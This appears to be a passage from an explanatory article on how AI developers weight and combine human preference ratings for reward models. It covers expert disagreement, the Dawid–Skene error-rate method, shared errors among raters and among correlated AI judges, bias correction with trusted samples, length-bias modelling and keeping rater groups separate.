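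Specialists in "the high-competence group" may not judge alike. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes an expert who gave 92 percent of responses a score of 2 when judging whether they kept appropriate boundaries, and another who spread the scores across 3, 4 and 5. The experts seem to have consistently applied different clinical standards, so their average score may not reflect any expert's judgment. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) likewise argues that disagreement among experts should be studied, not just cleaned out of the data. When experts differ in this way, bH in the formula depends on which ones the developer hired.

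### Estimating competence from agreement

To use the weighting rule, a developer needs to know each group's bias, but preference data rarely come with correct answers to measure it against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives the lack of correct answers as one reason the usual quality checks for annotators do not carry over to preference data. One alternative is to infer raters' competence from how much they agree with each other.

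Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the classic method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. They designed it for medical records, where several observers may classify the same patient differently. The method first guesses the correct answers, for example by taking the majority's choice. Assuming those guesses are right, it estimates how often each observer makes each kind of error. It then uses those error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

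Suppose one rater is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time. The first rater chooses response A, the others choose B, and both responses were equally likely to be better. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

A therefore has an 80 percent chance of being better, although it lost the vote by two to one.

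The Dawid–Skene method estimates a separate rate for each kind of error, so it can also allow for a rater who calls too many pairs a tie. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this advantage in a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. In one version, annotators missed items that belonged in a category more often than they wrongly included others. With three labels per item, majority voting and a vote weighted by each annotator's overall reliability both got 79.4 percent of the items right, while the Dawid–Skene method got 88.1 percent. Without the two bad annotators, reliability weighting performed almost the same as majority voting, and the Dawid–Skene method was still 3 to 3.5 points better.

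So agreement among annotators can help correct even a tendency they all share, but only if they make their mistakes on different items, so that some are right where others are wrong.

### When the majority shares the error

Suppose ten raters answer 100 questions. Six share a misconception that leads them to give the same wrong answers to 30 questions, but they answer the other 70 correctly. The other four raters answer all 100 correctly. If a developer scores raters by how often they agree with the majority, the six misinformed raters get 100 percent and the four accurate ones get 70 percent. Weighting the votes by these scores raises the wrong answers' share on the 30 questions from 60 to 68 percent (6 out of 8.8). Rescoring the raters against the weighted result changes nothing, because the same answers win.

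A method that assumes independent errors can make this worse. Under that assumption, the best weight for a rater is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. If the method estimates that the six are 99 percent accurate and the four are 70 percent accurate, the wrong side gets 89 percent of the weight. The method attributes the disagreements to errors by the four because, if errors were independent, six people would be even less likely than four to make the same 30 mistakes.

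Torrance (1994) found this pattern in a master's thesis on evaluating medical tests. When some observers' errors depend on each other, the statistical models usually underestimate those observers' error rates. The models overestimate the error rates of any independent observers in the group.

The same problem affects AI systems that judge other AI systems' answers, because such judges often have similar training data and make similar mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail. In its most extreme example, judges split about evenly when the correct answer is no. When the correct answer is yes, they tend to vote the same way, but they are as likely to agree on no as on yes. Each judge therefore votes yes half of the time whatever the correct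 answer is, and a method that considers only individual error rates gets no information from the votes. A method that also models how the judges depend on each other can treat a near-unanimous vote, even for no, as evidence that the correct answer is yes.

That example is artificial, but Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a similar result for judges who are each right more often than not. Methods that assume independence can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong, however many such judges vote. They also tested six AI judges on relevance, toxicity and summarisation tasks, and report that methods allowing for dependence did better than the classical ones. People who rate AI responses may be more varied than these models, but they can also share sources and working conditions.

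### What recent weighting experiments found

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used a Dawid–Skene model to estimate which response in each preference pair was better, and discarded pairs that the model classified as ties. They also gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. With their preferred settings, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, while a pair that five equally reliable raters split three to two has a weight of 0.51. Ordinary training on majority labels would give both pairs the same weight.

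MultiPref, one of their datasets, contains 10,461 comparisons and judgments from 227 people. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each comparison has judgments from two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts, defined as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't record who made each judgment.

Huang and colleagues trained two language models on these data with three methods and tested the resulting models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. Their approach improved 32 of 36 scores, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 came from one training method, SimPO, which had performed very poorly on HelpSteer2 without their approach.

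Some of the improvement may have come from discarding doubtful comparisons rather than finding better raters. In MultiPref, the share of comparisons ending in ties rose from 12 percent under simple aggregation to 29 percent. As a check, the researchers trained a model without the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence. Removing those pairs raised the Arena-Hard score from 43.7 to 45.2, about halfway to the full approach's 46.6. It barely improved performance on AlpacaEval 2, so the full approach had some further benefit.

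The results on HelpSteer2 also make it doubtful that the method works mainly by identifying competent people. The researchers did not know who had made each judgment, so they treated each position in the list of annotations as one person. They found consistent differences between positions and better scores after training, so the positions may contain useful information, but a score for a position does not measure anyone's competence.

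Reliability scores also depend on the scoring method. Huang and colleagues gave most raters in MultiPref scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the lowest scores went mainly to people who had judged very few pairs. *RE-PO* (2025) used another method on the same 227 raters, scoring most of them close to 1 and giving less weight to a smaller group with low scores. A developer should therefore not treat a score of 0.6 as a general measure of competence, or penalise a rater for a low score based on a handful of judgments.

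The benchmarks cannot show whether either method reduced a bias that raters shared. If the AI judge has the same stylistic bias as the raters, a model that learns the style they favor will score well. Agreement-based scores also don't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with unusual tastes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say the "true preference" in their model is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one correct answer.

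### Correcting the average with trusted judgments

A developer can measure the bias of the average on a small sample and subtract it, instead of changing the raters' weights. Suppose the 100 raters have scored a very large number of answers with an overall bias of B, and a trusted panel scores a random n of those answers. The raters' average score on those n answers minus the panel's average is an estimate of B, which the developer can subtract from the raters' other scores. If n is small, the estimate is noisy, and subtracting it in full may add more error than it removes.

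Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore allow a partial correction. In the simplest case, the developer adds a fraction a of the gap to the raters' average, which gives an expected squared error of

(1 − a)²B² + a²v/n

Here v is the variance of the gap from one answer to another. The first part is the remaining bias, and the second is noise from the small sample. The sum is smallest when

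a = B² / (B² + v/n)

A larger bias or a larger trusted sample justifies a stronger correction.

When only the general raters are biased, B is 0.35. With 50 trusted answers and a gap that typically varies by one point, the best choice of a is 0.86. The correction then leaves a typical error of about 0.13, compared with 0.27 from doubling the specialists' weight. When both groups share a bias of 0.5, which no choice of weights can reduce, the correction leaves about 0.14. When the biases are opposed, it leaves 0.09, compared with 0.22 from doubling. Real results would be somewhat worse, because the developer must estimate B from the same small sample.

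Frankel and colleagues apply this idea to each step of training, using a small set of human preferences to correct cheap labels from AI "teachers". They have not tested the method on labels from less competent people. In one experiment, they trained a reward model with human labels for 5 percent of the data and labels from teachers of varying quality for the rest. They then measured how often the model's preferences matched human preferences on new pairs.

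| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Always corrected in full | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the human and teacher labels did worse than training on human labels alone once the teacher's agreement with people fell to 66 percent. ABC-Align did best throughout, even in the last row, where the teacher was a reward model with a randomly initialised scoring layer that agreed with people no more often than chance. Its labels should have added almost no information, yet ABC-Align still beat training on human labels alone by 5 points. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from steadier training rather than from information in the teacher's labels.

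The correction moves the result towards the trusted judgments whether or not they are right. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical classification, warn that assuming a senior clinician makes no errors biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. If the trusted panel also overrates long answers by 0.2, a full correction leaves a bias of 0.2, even with a million trusted answers. Frankel and colleagues treat human preferences as the standard, so their experiment cannot detect a bias in those preferences.

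Trusted answers also help with weighting. Suppose the developer in the ten-rater example checks 20 questions chosen at random. The six misinformed raters will be wrong on about six of them, which shows that the majority's answers cannot serve as the standard. If the developer then estimates their accuracy at 70 percent and that of the other four at 99 percent, the logarithmic weights give the correct side 78 percent of the total weight on the disputed questions.

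### Modelling a known bias

If the developer already knows what the raters favour, the reward model can include it explicitly. For length, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c × d))

where d is how much longer A is than B, and c is how strongly raters favour extra length. Training estimates c along with the scores a and b. The developer then leaves out c × d when using the scores to train a chatbot. Unlike reweighting, this can remove a bias that general raters and specialists share.

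Estimating c is difficult. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, the estimate may include some of the raters' preference for accuracy, and the chatbot will learn to leave out useful information. Comparing responses with the same content and different lengths reduces this risk. Even then, knowing c is not enough to tell whether raters were wrong to want more detail. The method also does not correct biases that the developer has not thought of.

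Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence between judges instead of a particular feature of the responses. If that dependence is the same whichever answer is correct, the best way to combine the judges' votes is still a weighted vote, but with weights and a threshold adjusted for their tendency to agree. This doesn't require knowing why the judges make the same mistakes, but it does require enough data to estimate how their votes depend on each other.

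### Changing what raters do

Better instructions can prevent some errors. Developers can give sources to raters who miss false claims because they can't look them up, and can offer a "no preference" option so that raters with no real preference don't have to guess. Raters do use such options. In the filtered version of MultiPref that *ResponseRank* used, about 26 percent of the judgments were ties.

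Developers can also ask raters several specific questions instead of asking which response is better overall. Raters might judge accuracy, clarity and endorsement of the user's view separately, and developers can then give experts more weight only on the questions where they are less biased. In *Style Over Substance*, that would mean giving experts more weight on accuracy but not necessarily on length.

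Chi and colleagues' lay raters missed 40 percent of the endorsement cases even though the researchers had asked them about that behaviour, so specific questions are not always enough. Two AI judges that used the same definitions agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters, so AI judges might help where specialists are scarce. Their answers would still need regular checks against specialists' answers, because AI judges can share errors too.

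### Keeping groups separate

A developer can also train separate reward models on the specialists' and the general raters' judgments, then choose which to use for each purpose. The specialists' model might score medical facts while the general raters' model scores tone. Keeping the models separate avoids averaging opposed biases into a result that describes neither group.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite jury learning, an earlier method that keeps dissenting views instead of merging everyone's answers into one majority label. They also cite a study by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved individual annotators' perspectives could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

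Training a separate model for each group of raters gives each model fewer judgments to learn from. If all raters are equally noisy, an average over 30 specialists has more than three times the variance of an average over 100 raters. Separate models also don't remove bias within a group, and someone has to decide when to use each one.

### Checks before reweighting

Before weighting raters by competence, a developer should define what counts as an error. On a medical question, an error might be a choice that a rater would reverse after seeing reliable evidence. If nobody can define an error on questions about tone, competence weighting has nothing to correct there.

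Next, the developer should have raters judge a few of the same pairs again, with the responses reordered or the prompt slightly reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items can reveal problems. Giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves at random may then help. But raters who misread the instructions can still answer consistently, so the developer should also ask raters how they understood the question.

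Only a trusted sample can show whether the groups' biases satisfy the weighting rule. The developer should estimate bL and bH separately for each type of question, because an average over all questions can hide opposite biases. If the difference between the groups' scores typically varies by one point from answer to answer, about 16 answers are enough to detect a difference in bias of 0.5 points, and about 400 are needed to detect 0.1 points. These figures follow the common standard that a difference should be at least twice its standard error. The trusted panel should not consist of the specialists whose ratings may be given more weight, because they would then appear unbiased by definition.

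The same sample can reveal shared mistakes. If two raters are each wrong on 30 percent of the questions and err independently, both will be wrong on about 9 percent. In the ten-rater example, any two misinformed raters are both wrong on 30 percent. Scores based on agreement are unsafe when the overlap is far above what independent errors would produce, although some of that overlap may come from questions that are hard for everyone.

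The developer should then test the new weights on trusted questions that weren't used to set them, and check which raters gained influence. If most of the specialists come from one country or profession, their tastes will gain weight along with their knowledge.

Some people will still disagree even when everyone has the facts and understands the question the same way. Giving specialists extra weight can then reverse the majority's choice without correcting any mistake, just as a knowledge test for voters can.

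In such cases, specialists' knowledge gives them no more right to decide than anyone else. When raters' preferences are genuine, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend methods that represent several views. A chatbot could ask users how much detail they want, or learn it from their earlier requests. Where it must behave the same way for everyone, as with a rule about when to challenge a user's moral views, the developer has to choose whose preferences count and how much. The developer should publish that choice as a policy instead of hiding it in competence weights, so that the people affected can object.
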